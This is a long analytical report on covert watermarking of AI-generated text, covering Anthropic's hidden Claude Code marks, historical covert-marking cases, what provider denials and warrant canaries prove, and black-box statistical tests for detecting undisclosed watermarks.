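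Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and had accused several Chinese companies of distilling its models. In June it told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, Bork reports in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*. Shihipar said the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marks "for a while". It removed them in version 2.1.197, released on 1 July. According to Agentpedia, the public list of changes for that version did not mention the removal either.

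A week later, China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and told users to uninstall the program or upgrade. Alibaba had already told its staff to stop using it. Anthropic answered that people in China were never authorised to use Claude Code, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026).

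China warned that the tool could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. The hidden marks showed only whether the time zone and server name matched certain lists. In *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, the Chinese security company Antiy confirmed that the marks existed but found too little evidence to call the program spyware. It also could not determine what Anthropic's servers did with the marks. Penligent, a security company, points out that Anthropic has not published how it processed them or how long it kept the data.

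These marks were in prompts sent to Anthropic, not in Claude's answers, so text that a user copied and published would not have carried them. The watermark Anthropic announced in August does stay with copied text. Nobody has reported that a government asked for the marks or received information from them. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company works with "other labs, government, and partners" on distillation. The remark was about distillation in general, so it is weak evidence that a government was involved in this code.

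### Comparing the cases

| Case | What was hidden | Who knew | How long it stayed hidden | How it came out | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer dots | Date, time and printer serial number on each page | Manufacturers and government agencies | About 20 years; the code itself until 2005 | Press reports, then study of printed pages | Xerox admitted the dots but indicated that only the Secret Service could read them |
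| Crypto AG | Weakened encryption and the identity of the owners | Intelligence agencies and a few executives | 50 years for the ownership, with public allegations from the 1990s | Suspicious staff, then leaked agency histories | Denied the allegations |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | A possible secret number that makes the output predictable | Apparently the NSA; RSA denies that it knew | About a year for the possible weakness, seven for evidence of intent | Analysis of the public formula, then leaked memos | RSA denied knowingly weakening its products |
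| Claude Code | Time zone and server matches in prompts | Anthropic staff | About three months | Inspection of the program on users' computers | Called it an experiment against resale and distillation, and removed it |

The cases make covert watermarking plausible because large organisations have built such schemes into products and kept them secret. In the three cases that involved governments, the known methods were requests, ownership and influence over a standard, rather than court orders. Manufacturers added the printer tracking dots although no law required it. Limits on an agency's power to compel a provider therefore do not rule out a secret arrangement that the provider accepts.

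However, none of these cases closely matches an AI text watermark. The printer code had no key, so researchers could work it out by comparing pages. Claude Code's marks were in a program that anyone could take apart, and users could also have found them in the requests leaving their computers. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) recommends that developers capture such requests in full and check them for unusual characters.

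Crypto AG's customers had the machines in their own offices, yet most of them kept using the equipment for years. Chatbot users have less to inspect, because they see only the finished text. Even a correct warning about a possible back door may not settle whether anyone intended it. Cryptographers knew in 2007 how a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG could work, but evidence that the NSA had probably intended one came from documents leaked six years later.

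These cases also don't show that hidden schemes always come out, because a scheme that nobody has discovered can't be among them. The known cases probably overrepresent schemes that left something for outsiders to examine or that many people had to know about. There is also a bias toward overestimating how common covert marking is, because inspections that find nothing rarely make the news. Four exposed cases therefore can't be used to estimate its frequency. The three months that Claude Code's marks lasted are a particularly poor guide to how long a mark could stay hidden on a provider's servers, where no user can inspect the code.

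## How much does a provider's denial or silence prove?

A denial is good evidence only if a provider with something to hide would be unlikely to make it, and silence is suspicious only if a provider with nothing to hide would probably have spoken. An example with invented numbers shows how much either should change the estimated probability that a provider is hiding something.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 providers, or 2%, secretly mark their output, and 95% of those 20 say nothing about covert marking. Suppose 60% of the other 980 also say nothing, because nobody has asked or because their lawyers prefer not to comment. Then 19 silent providers have a covert mark and 588 don't. The chance that a silent provider has a covert mark is therefore 19 in 607, or about 3.1%, which is only about one percentage point higher than the 2% for all providers.

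The remaining providers all deny it. One of the 20 denies it falsely and 392 of the 980 deny it truthfully, so the chance that a denial is false is 1 in 393, or about 0.25%. The denial is much stronger evidence than the silence, but only because the example assumes that few providers lie.

The table shows how the results change with that assumption and others.

| Assumption | Covert providers that deny | Other providers that deny | Chance of a covert mark after silence | Chance after a denial |
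|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 40% | 3.1% | 0.25% |
| Gag orders silence every covert provider | 0% | 40% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Covert providers under gag orders leave old denials online | 40% | 40% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Half of covert providers lie | 50% | 40% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Someone asks every provider directly | 5% | 90% | 16% | 0.11% |

A gag order hardly changes how much silence proves, since most providers that watermark covertly would be silent anyway. It weakens denials more. A company that denied covert watermarking last year and receives a secret order today may leave the old denial on its website, because removing it would hint at the order. If providers that watermark covertly are as likely as others to have a denial online, a denial is no evidence that a provider isn't doing it.

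The 2% starting point matters too. Someone who starts at 20% would end at about 28% after silence and 3% after a denial.

### When Google would not say no

The last row of the table suggests that refusing to answer a direct question is much more suspicious than never raising the subject. But a dispute over British surveillance orders shows why even a refusal can mislead.

In early 2025, after the first reports of Britain's secret order to Apple, Senator Ron Wyden's office asked American technology companies whether they had received such orders. According to Wyden (2025), Apple and Google answered that the law would bar them from disclosing an order if they had received one. Meta replied on 17 March that it had "not received an order to backdoor our encrypted services".

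Pixel Envy's *Google Has Also Probably Received a U.K. Backdoor Demand* reasonably concluded that a company without an order could have said so. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Washington Post (2025) that Google's answer sounded "a little bit like a cry for help". After the newspaper published its story in July, Google said that it had not received a notice and had never built a back door into its encrypted products.

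Apple turned out to have a notice. If Google's later statement is true, Google did not have one, yet both companies gave the same answer. Some companies refuse to discuss secret orders as a matter of policy, so that their silence reveals nothing when an order does arrive. A refusal from such a company should barely change the estimate, but a refusal is more worrying if the company has answered similar questions before.

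### What one denial covers

A true denial can still leave a lot open. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its watermark "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat". Here is how that sentence fares on five questions that apply to any denial:

- Does it cover all products? It makes no exceptions, and Anthropic says it applies the mark at the level of the model, whichever product the text comes from. But the sentence is about the announced watermark and does not say that this is the only hidden signal. Anthropic separately rules out hidden characters in Claude's text. Neither statement would have covered the marks in Claude Code, which were in users' requests.
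- Does it cover all keys? It rules out key binding, but it does not say who holds the keys, so an agency could have a copy without making the sentence false.
- Does it cover future changes? No. The sentence is in the present tense, and Anthropic has not promised to keep the mark anonymous.
- Does it cover cloud partners? It covers Anthropic's mark on Claude text from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It can't vouch for a second mark that a partner or an app developer adds.
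- Does it cover government customers? Neither the explanation nor the support page mentions special versions for governments. If Anthropic gave an agency its own key for its staff, the mark would identify an organisation, and the sentence would be false unless readers took it to exclude such contracts.

Even a complete denial can go out of date quickly. The updates to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) show the company marking images in May, audio by July and text in the EU from October. Anyone relying in October on OpenAI's May statement would have been wrong about audio and text. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* warns that new rules in other countries could change providers' terms again with little notice.

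To close these gaps, a provider would have to state that, since a given date, no text from any of its models has carried a signal that distinguishes one customer from another. It would also have to state that nobody outside the company has held a key or had undisclosed access to a detector, and that it will announce any change before making it. Journalists and large customers could ask providers to confirm each part separately. They would then at least know what to ask more about if a provider confirmed some parts and declined to confirm others.

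### What a false denial could cost

The original example assumed that only 5% of covert providers would lie. The main reason to expect a low figure is that lying can have serious consequences for the provider, depending on the law and the chance of discovery.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. The law firm Reed Smith summarises the test for deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A false claim that a watermark is anonymous could well meet this test, as could a true description of the watermark that leaves out its ability to identify users.

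Sayyed (2026), in comments to the FTC, cites the agency's cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over claims about their AI products. Workado advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was only 53% accurate on general text. Outsiders could test that claim by running the detector. To check a claim about a secret key, the FTC would need the company's internal records, which it has the power to demand if it first has a reason to investigate.

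Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), secretly steering an AI system's output against users' expectations could be deceptive, even if a company did it to comply with state law. According to Inside Privacy, the proposal is aimed at undisclosed objectives that differ from what users expect. Tracking users fits that description, but the proposal is mainly about accuracy and objectivity, and a watermark that preserves the model's word probabilities doesn't necessarily make answers less accurate. The ordinary rule against deception is a firmer basis for a case. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order.

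Companies with publicly traded shares, such as Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, also risk lawsuits from investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, but can sue if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. The case involved a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. An investor sued because the company had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in fuel, and its share price fell by 41% after it announced a drop in storage contracts.

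A provider that never mentions watermarks would therefore be fairly safe from such a suit. It would be telling a half-truth, however, if it said its mark showed only whether an AI wrote a text while also using the mark to identify customers. Investors would still have to prove that the secret mattered to the value of their shares. The Court noted that a separate law penalises companies for omitting required facts from the documents they file when selling new securities, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce its own disclosure rules.

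The *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977* requires listed companies to keep accurate financial records, but the head of a national security agency, acting with presidential authority, can exempt a company by written directive for secret government work. A directive lasts a year unless renewed. A company could therefore keep payments for a secret watermarking project out of its ordinary books. The exemption covers only the accounting rules, so it does not permit false statements to investors.

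EU law allows larger fines. Breaking the marking rules in Article 50 of the AI Act can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a provider that marks its text as required and also secretly identifies users may not break Article 50. EU data protection law fits that case better, and it allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for breaking its duty to inform people. The AI Act also allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, so a written answer to a regulator deserves more weight than a blog post.

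These maximums deter less when discovery is unlikely. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, a 4% fine would be €800 million. If the company thought its chance of being caught was 1%, the expected fine would be €8 million, and losing customers' trust might worry it more.

### Contracts and whistleblowers

Business customers can ask for a promise in their contract, which they can enforce without waiting for a regulator. They may need one, because OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* for Europe does not cover content that the company processes for business customers, such as API users, whose own agreements apply instead. A useful clause would forbid marks that identify the customer or its staff, require notice of any change and let the customer end the contract after a breach. Such clauses often exempt whatever the law requires, so they protect better against a provider's voluntary cooperation with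 a government than against a secret order. Ordinary users get standard terms and have little chance to negotiate them.

Employees are most likely to know that a company's statement is false, as Crypto AG's engineers did. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. US law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. Neither system protects an employee who gives a classified order to a newspaper. The threat of exposure is therefore more likely to deter a company from lying for its own reasons than from lying to comply with a classified order.

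### Transparency reports

Technology companies publish counts of the government demands they receive, but the figures for secret demands are too vague to show whether a company received any. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives the number of US national security demands in the second half of 2025 as 0–249, affecting 0–249 accounts. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives 0–99 for all of 2024, published after a one-year delay.

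US law allows companies to report these demands only in such ranges, so a company that received none must publish the same range as one that received 200. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish more exact figures, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023. In the earlier example, a range that starts at zero would not change the 2% estimate.

The reports are also poorly suited to showing whether an agency has a watermark key, because both companies count requests for user data. An order to hand over a key that all customers share would not ask for any particular user's data, so it might not appear in the tables. If an agency obtained a key through a contract or by theft, there would be no request to count.

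Anthropic also says it notifies users when a government asks for their information, unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. But an agency that used its own copy of the key to read the watermark in a public post would not trigger such a notice.

### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a regularly updated statement that a company has not received a secret order. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that it received one. The idea relies on a difference in US law: courts can forbid a company to reveal an order, but it is much less clear that they can force it to publish a lie. No US court appears to have decided whether withdrawing a canary breaks a gag order.

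Companies still use warrant canaries. Sayari, a business data company, declares in its *Warrant Canary* (2026) that it has received no national security letters or FISA orders. It reissues the statement every quarter and warns that a missing or altered one may mean something has changed. The *Warrant canary* (2026) of artist.tools, a service for musicians, gives a date for the next update and tells readers they may assume the worst if that update doesn't appear.

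Past canaries have been hard to interpret. In its report for 2014, Reddit stated that it had never received a national security letter or a similar secret order. It left the statement out of its next report, and its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment. Riseup, an email service popular with activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, and many users feared that the government was spying on political groups. In February 2017 Riseup revealed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants, which concerned an extortion ring and ransomware. Its canary was so broad that an ordinary criminal investigation was enough to keep Riseup from renewing it.

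A canary can still be stronger evidence than silence. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 providers have received a secret order about watermarks and 70% of them withdraw their canary, while 2% of the other providers miss an update through carelessness. About 34 canaries would then be missing, 14 of them because of an order. A missing canary would therefore raise the estimated probability that a provider has received an order from 2% to about 42%. That is a good reason to investigate, though a false alarm would still be slightly more likely.

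None of the main AI providers appears to publish a canary about watermark keys. A useful one would have to cover requests to hand over a key, change a mark or open a detector, whether or not they were legally binding. Canaries might not be lawful everywhere. Withdrawing one could break the secrecy rules on British technical capability notices, and Australia has made it an offence to disclose even the absence of a certain kind of warrant for journalists' data.

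### Asking the government instead

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask an agency for its records without going through the provider. US agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA gave this response when a journalist asked about its efforts to keep the story out of the press.

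The NSA has already used the same answer to avoid disclosing any dealings with Google, which now runs a major AI service. After Google announced in January 2010 that hackers had attacked it from China, newspapers reported that the company was seeking the NSA's help. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked the NSA for its communications with Google. The agency refused to say whether it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012.

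An agency's refusal to confirm or deny that it has records is no evidence of a secret arrangement, because the agency has to give this answer whether or not the records exist. If it refused only when it had records, the refusal would reveal them. Even a reply that the agency found no records may mean little, because Congress has exempted the operational files of some intelligence agencies from ordinary searches.

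Requests are more likely to succeed when the activity is already public, as the printer dots were when the Secret Service released its list of companies. The EU Code openly gives police access to detectors, so a request for the number of texts a police force has checked is more likely to get an answer than a question about secret keys.

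## Can outsiders find an undisclosed watermark by testing a model's output?

Outsiders can find some watermarks without the key through black-box testing, which means sending a model many prompts and looking for patterns in its answers. The published tests work well on open models that researchers have watermarked themselves, but are less reliable on commercial services. In September 2026, ten versions of one test failed to find the watermark that Anthropic says is in Claude Fable 5.1.

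### Checking the characters

The simplest check is to list the character codes in a single answer from the model. Anyone can use it to test Anthropic's statement that its watermark adds no hidden characters.

In 2025 Rumi Technologies reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models were putting narrow no-break spaces in longer answers, such as essays. This character, U+202F, looks much like an ordinary space but prevents a line break. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, OpenAI told Rumi that the characters were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning" and not an intentional watermark. Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards a model for good answers.

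Aragon Research thought the systematic placement of the spaces suggested that they were not random, but good typography would also place them systematically. In the Hacker News discussion *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text*, a commenter pointed out that Rumi's examples, such as "FY 2025" and "$8.7 billion", were places where a careful typesetter might well use such a space. Users of OpenAI's forum later found the same spaces in GPT-5's answers, and one of them avoided the spaces by telling the model not to use the character. This suggests that the model was choosing the spaces, because the prompt would not have affected software that added marks after the model had finished writing.

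A space that appears in "FY 2025" for every user can't identify who generated the text. To do that, the characters in the same sentence would have to differ between users. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion recalled that Tesla had reportedly traced leaks by varying the spaces in internal emails. A tester could look for such a scheme by using two accounts to request the same sentence and comparing the character codes in the outputs.

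### Three statistical tests

Finding a watermark in a model's choice of words requires statistical analysis of many answers. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents three tests, each for a different family of watermarks.

The red-green test is for watermarks that favour some words (green) over others (red), with the split depending on the last few tokens. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. They used ten verbs and nine digits, and collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations.

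An unmarked model may choose plums more often after "bought" than after "picked", but the digits should make little difference. A watermark that depends only on the last few tokens raises or lowers the chance of plums in the same way whenever the sentence ends in 3333, whichever verb is used.

To measure this, the test takes the fruit that the model chose most often overall and flags each combination of digit and verb in which that fruit was unusually rare or common for the verb. For each digit, it counts how many verbs have a flag in the same direction. The score is the highest count minus the lowest. For example, if the model picks plums unusually rarely after 3333 with all ten verbs, but 7777 makes no difference with any verb, the score is 10. The test then shuffles the 90 results 10,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a score that high by chance, and a low p-value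 is evidence of a watermark.

The second test is for watermarks that take their random numbers from a fixed secret list, starting at a random place for each answer. The same prompt and starting place always give the same text, so the model can give only as many different answers to a prompt as the list has starting places. The researchers sent the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counted the different 50-token answers. An unmarked model should give about 1,000. By their formula, a model with a list of 256 numbers would give about 251, and one with a list of 2,048 would give about 791. The researchers also used the count to estimate the list's length. For a list of 2,048, their estimates on five models ranged from 1,831 to 2,107.

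Some watermarks switch off when the preceding words repeat a context they have already marked, and the third test uses this. The tester asks the model to write out a random string and then pick one of two fruits. If the tester keeps using the same string, the watermark stays off and the answers show the model's natural preference. The tester then repeats the question, making sure each time that the software no longer has the string stored, for example by waiting or switching accounts. If the model picked the first fruit 55% of the time in the first round and 90% in the second, a watermark is the likely cause.

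The table shows results for five Llama and Mistral models, where a p-value below 5% counts as a detection. The ranges cover different models and different versions of each watermark, and the costs are based on GPT-4o prices from November 2024.

| Test | Sign of a watermark | Queries | Cost | Marked models detected | Unmarked models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | Preferences that depend on the last few tokens | About 9,000 | Under $3 | 54–100% | 0–5% |
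| Fixed list | Too few different answers | 1,000 | About $0.30 | 100% | 0% |
| Repeated context | Choices that change once a context has been used | 150 | About $0.10 | 56–100% | 2–10% |

At a stricter 1% threshold, none of the tests flagged an unmarked model, but the lowest detection rate fell to 10% for the red-green test and 12% for the repeated-context test. A tester who wants few false alarms will therefore miss some watermarks.

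In 2024 Gloaguen and colleagues also ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no strong evidence of a watermark in any of them. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, for Claude 3 on the repeated-context test. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 73% of the time. These results are weak evidence about current models, since all three models have been replaced and several providers have announced text watermarks.

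After Google published SynthID-Text, the researchers added the watermark to Gemma-7B, one of Google's open models, and the red-green test found it easily, but only when the run of digits was exactly as long as the context the watermark used. The same test found no watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google's API. This was consistent with Google's statement that it had put the watermark in the Gemini app and website. The researchers did not test the website, where they would have had to collect the answers by hand.

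### Why an unbiased mark still leaves a pattern

These tests can find several of the many watermarks whose designers promise that the mark leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the promise holds only on average over all possible keys. A provider, however, typically uses one key or a few.

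In Anthropic's example, Claude might follow "The weather today was cold and" with "overcast" or "grey". If both words are equally probable, a rule like Aaronson's would produce "overcast" under half of all possible keys and "grey" under the other half, so the average across keys is 50:50. But with any one key, the model would produce the same word every time it reached that point with the same probabilities.

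The same key might pick "overcast" after one set of words and "grey" after another, so across thousands of different sentences, each word would appear about as often as it would without a watermark. Counting words in ordinary text therefore doesn't reveal the watermark. To find it, an outsider has to return the model to the same context repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues test for undisclosed watermarks with a method called Water-Probe. They ask the model to write an arbitrary string, such as "abcd", and then name a country with a large population. The string is the context for the next word, so changing it has much the same effect as changing the watermark's key. Suppose a different string moves the answers from India towards China. If a watermark caused the shift, the same change of string should cause a similar shift in the answers to another question with similar possible answers. Without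 a watermark, the two shifts should be unrelated.

The similarity score is close to 0 when the shifts are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Across nine open models, it averaged 0.03 without a watermark, 0.42 with the early KGW watermark and 0.85 with Aaronson's scheme. Aaronson's scheme preserves the model's probabilities on average, but it was the easiest to find because using a single key removes all randomness from the output. About 1,000 samples were enough for stable results.

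The researchers wrote a different prompt for marks that start at a random place in a secret list. The model first writes a random letter, number and animal, such as "A one cat", and then answers the question. Two answers that begin with the same three words probably used the same part of the list, so the tester can group them. With this prompt, the researchers found all eight watermarks they tried, but they needed at least 10,000 samples.

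Like the red-green test, this method could make an unmarked model look slightly suspicious, because the string "abcd" might influence the answer for reasons unrelated to a watermark. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by treating a similarity of 0.1 as normal. But they used only three runs of each experiment to estimate how much the score varies, so their confidence levels are rough.

### Testing a model with a known watermark

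Once Anthropic had disclosed its watermark, outsiders could try these methods on a commercial model that should test positive. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran ten versions of the red-green test on Claude Fable 5.1 in September, using different digits, fruits and ways of sending the requests. None found a watermark. The tests used only 5 to 13 answers per combination instead of 100, but that was enough to find a standard SynthID-Text mark on a small open model.

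One possible reason is that the provider's software checks the prompt for repeated text. SynthID-Text does not mark a word if the few tokens before it have already occurred. The published code looks for repeats only in the answer, but a provider could make it check the prompt as well, to keep the watermark out of passages the model copies from the user. The red-green prompt contains the run of digits, so the software would treat the digits in the answer as a repeat and would not mark the fruit, which is the word the test measures.

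Desyatirikov confirmed this on the open model. The test gave a score of 9 when the software ignored the prompt, but only 1 when it checked the prompt. A score of 1 is the same as with no watermark, although the watermark was still active elsewhere. Anthropic has not said how its version treats the prompt.

One fix was to keep the digits out of the prompt by describing them, for example as twelve copies of the digit 3. This test flagged the open model even without a watermark, because naming a digit made the model prefer certain fruits. Another design asked for two lines of text and compared repeated contexts with new ones. It worked on the open model, but when Desyatirikov tried it on Claude, it flagged Fable and also Haiku 4.5, which had no watermark at the time. Asking for the same number twice had changed even Fable's first choice of fruit, which was bananas 42% of the time, compared with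 13% when the numbers were different.

The final version asked the model to copy a 40-digit number, removing the spaces between its digits, and then name a fruit. It used nine numbers that differed only in the last digit. Fable chose kiwis about 70% of the time when the last digit was 1 or 2, but about 20% of the time when it was 3, 5 or 6. The differences were much smaller for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic said were not watermarked at the time.

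This looked like a watermark, but Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others. Under Desyatirikov's preset rules, uneven refusals made the result inconclusive. An unmarked open model also showed a swing as large as Fable's in the same test, so the size of the effect could not show whether Fable's output was watermarked.

Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 to its list of marked models. Desyatirikov sent both models the same prompts again and also tested two newer models. In the table, the swing is the difference in the share of the model's most common fruit between the last digit that raised it most and the one that lowered it most, after allowing for the effect of the verb.

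| Model | Month tested (2026) | Listed as marked | Swing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 57 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 12 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 47 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 39 |

Sonnet 5 is the most informative case because the test compared the same model before and after Anthropic listed it as marked. Its swing almost quadrupled, and there were no refusals to distort the result. A natural preference for certain digits would be unlikely to appear within two months, although Anthropic does not say whether it changed anything else about the model in that time. If Anthropic's list is correct, the test missed Haiku 4.5's watermark.

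The last digits that made Sonnet 5 choose kiwis more often were largely the same as those for Fable, with a correlation of 0.86. The two newer models also showed much the same pattern. If each model had its own key, the favoured digits should differ between models, so the models probably share a key or a small set of keys. Anthropic has not published this, but Desyatirikov seems to have discovered it by prompting the models. Desyatirikov compared models rather than customers, so the results don't show whether each customer has a separate key.

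### Comparing two accounts

A tester can look for separate keys by sending the same prompts from two accounts. The numbers in this example are only an illustration.

Suppose the tester writes 200 prompts that each lead the model to choose between two equally likely words, with the same words before the choice every time. The tester sends each prompt twice from account A and twice from account B, for a total of 800 requests. For each prompt, the tester checks whether A's two answers match, whether B's two answers match, and whether A's first answer matches B's first.

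Without a watermark, each answer is like a coin toss, so about 100 of the 200 pairs should match in every comparison. If all users share one key and the key fully determines the choice, all 200 pairs should match, both within and between accounts. If each account has its own key, each account's answers should match each other, but account A's answers should match account B's only about half the time.

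The table also includes a weaker mark, like the one in OpenAI's example, where the key shifts a 50:50 choice to 70:30. Two answers generated with the same key then match on that choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

| Watermark | A's answers match each other | B's answers match each other | A's answers match B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shared key determines the word | 200 | 200 | 200 |
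| Separate keys determine the word | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Shared key shifts the odds to 70:30 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Separate keys shift the odds to 70:30 | 116 | 116 | 100 |

Chance alone usually produces 86 to 114 matches, so a count of 200 leaves no doubt, but a count of 116 is only suggestive. With 2,000 prompts, the weaker mark would produce about 1,160 matches within each account, while chance would rarely produce more than 1,045.

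SynthID-Text's output depends partly on chance because the sampler draws the candidates at random. With thirty rounds and two competitors per match, at least about 180 of the 200 pairs should match under the same key. With only one round, about 112 would match, which is hard to tell from no watermark. One-round marks were also hard to detect in Desyatirikov's experiments on the open model. The red-green test found them in only 13% of trials, even with 1,000 answers per combination, but it found two-round marks every time with only ten answers per combination.

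The two-account test has an advantage over the red-green test because a model's natural preferences should affect both accounts equally. If an unmarked model picks one of the two words 80% of the time, two answers will match 68% of the time, whichever accounts they come from. A tester could mistake this match rate for evidence of a shared key, but not of separate keys. To avoid mistaking a natural preference for a shared key, the tester can change an unimportant word just before the choice. A natural preference should mostly survive the change, whereas a watermarked choice would in effect be randomized again.

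The test could also reveal a watermark that encodes an account number. In the 127-bit code that Janas and colleagues describe, any two accounts differ in at least 35 bits. If the word choices covered all 127 bits evenly, the two accounts' watermarks would favour the same word in at most 72% of the choices.

### Other reasons why accounts might differ

Answers that match within accounts but not between them do not prove that each account has its own key, because caching can produce the same pattern. If a service saves its reply to a prompt and resends it when the same user repeats the prompt, all of A's answers will match, and so will all of B's, even without a watermark. The tester can prevent this by making each request slightly different. Desyatirikov put a new request number at the start of every prompt, far enough from the tested words that it should not affect the mark.

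Hidden instructions are harder to rule out. Chat services often give the model text that the user doesn't see, such as the date, the user's location or notes from earlier conversations. If account A's notes mention a love of kiwis, the model will favour kiwis for A but not for B. Using new accounts with memory turned off reduces the risk, and the API is usually better because the developer writes most of the instructions. Both accounts should also have the same subscription and be in the same country. OpenAI, for example, planned to mark text by default only in the EU, so accounts in Berlin and Boston could produce different output without any individual tracking.

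A model update can also look like a difference between accounts if the tester finishes with A before starting on B. Alternating between the accounts mostly solves this, since an update then affects both at the same point. Alternating doesn't help if the provider gives different versions to different users at the same time, as companies do when they try out changes. Google's experiment on 20 million Gemini responses, for example, added the watermark to only some of them. If A had been in the watermarked group and B had not, only A's answers would have matched more often than chance.

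A random salt hides a watermark instead of imitating one. A salt is a random number that the software mixes with the key. If it changes with every request, all three comparisons will give about 100 matches. A provider that switches between a few keys only partly hides the watermark. If it chooses at random from four shared keys, two requests will use the same key a quarter of the time, and about 125 of the 200 pairs will match.

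Testing more accounts makes the result easier to interpret. If ten new accounts with the same settings each give consistent results across repeated tests, but no two accounts match, an experiment that divides users into two groups can't explain the pattern. Separate keys for each account are then the most likely explanation, provided the tester has ruled out caching. The accounts should belong to unrelated people or organisations, because a provider might give one key to a whole company.

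### Trying the test on a disclosed watermark first

A test that finds no watermark means little unless the tester has shown that it can find one on a similar service, a check known as a positive control. Without Anthropic's announcement, people could easily have taken the ten tests that found nothing on Fable as evidence that it had no watermark.

Claude is now an obvious control, although Haiku 4.5 shows that a test may work on one marked model and fail on another from the same company. Gemini is harder to use as a control. Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026 that, according to Google, SynthID marks text generated through the Gemini app and website, so a tester who used the API might be testing unmarked text.

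OpenAI's API may offer the best control, because business customers can turn the watermark on themselves. A tester could run the same prompts with the watermark on and off. The same comparison made the Sonnet 5 results informative, but this one would not have a two-month gap. If the test could not distinguish watermarked from unwatermarked output, a negative result on another OpenAI product would be very weak evidence that the product had no watermark.

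No provider is known to give each account its own key, so a tester would have to build that control. The tester could run an open model with SynthID-Text, using one key for all requests from "account A" and another for those from "account B", then repeat the experiment with a shared key and with no watermark. If the results matched the three patterns in the table, that would show that the method works in principle. The tester would still need a control on the commercial service, because the two-line test also worked on an open model and then gave a false alarm on Claude.

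Access to the provider's detector would make controls much more useful. If the detector found a watermark in the answers that the tester's method missed, the method would be at fault. Desyatirikov could not use Anthropic's detector and has asked for access.

No one appears to have published a two-account test of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Claude would be a good first model to test, because Anthropic has said its mark cannot be traced to a person or organisation. If answers from unrelated accounts matched as often as answers from the same account, and clearly more often than chance, that would be independent evidence that those accounts shared a key.

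## Why can a clean test not prove that there is no watermark?

A provider can hide a watermark from black-box tests in ways that better testing can't overcome. It can use a watermark that nobody can detect without the key, or it can put an ordinary watermark only on output that the testers never see. A clean test can therefore make a hidden watermark less likely, but it can't rule one out.

### The guessing game

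*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines an undetectable watermark through a guessing game. A tester can send any prompts to two models, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. One model is the ordinary one, and the other is either the same model or a watermarked version of it, and the tester has to work out which.

The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient tester, the following difference is negligible:

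|P(tester says "watermarked" when the model is watermarked) − P(tester says "watermarked" when it is not)|

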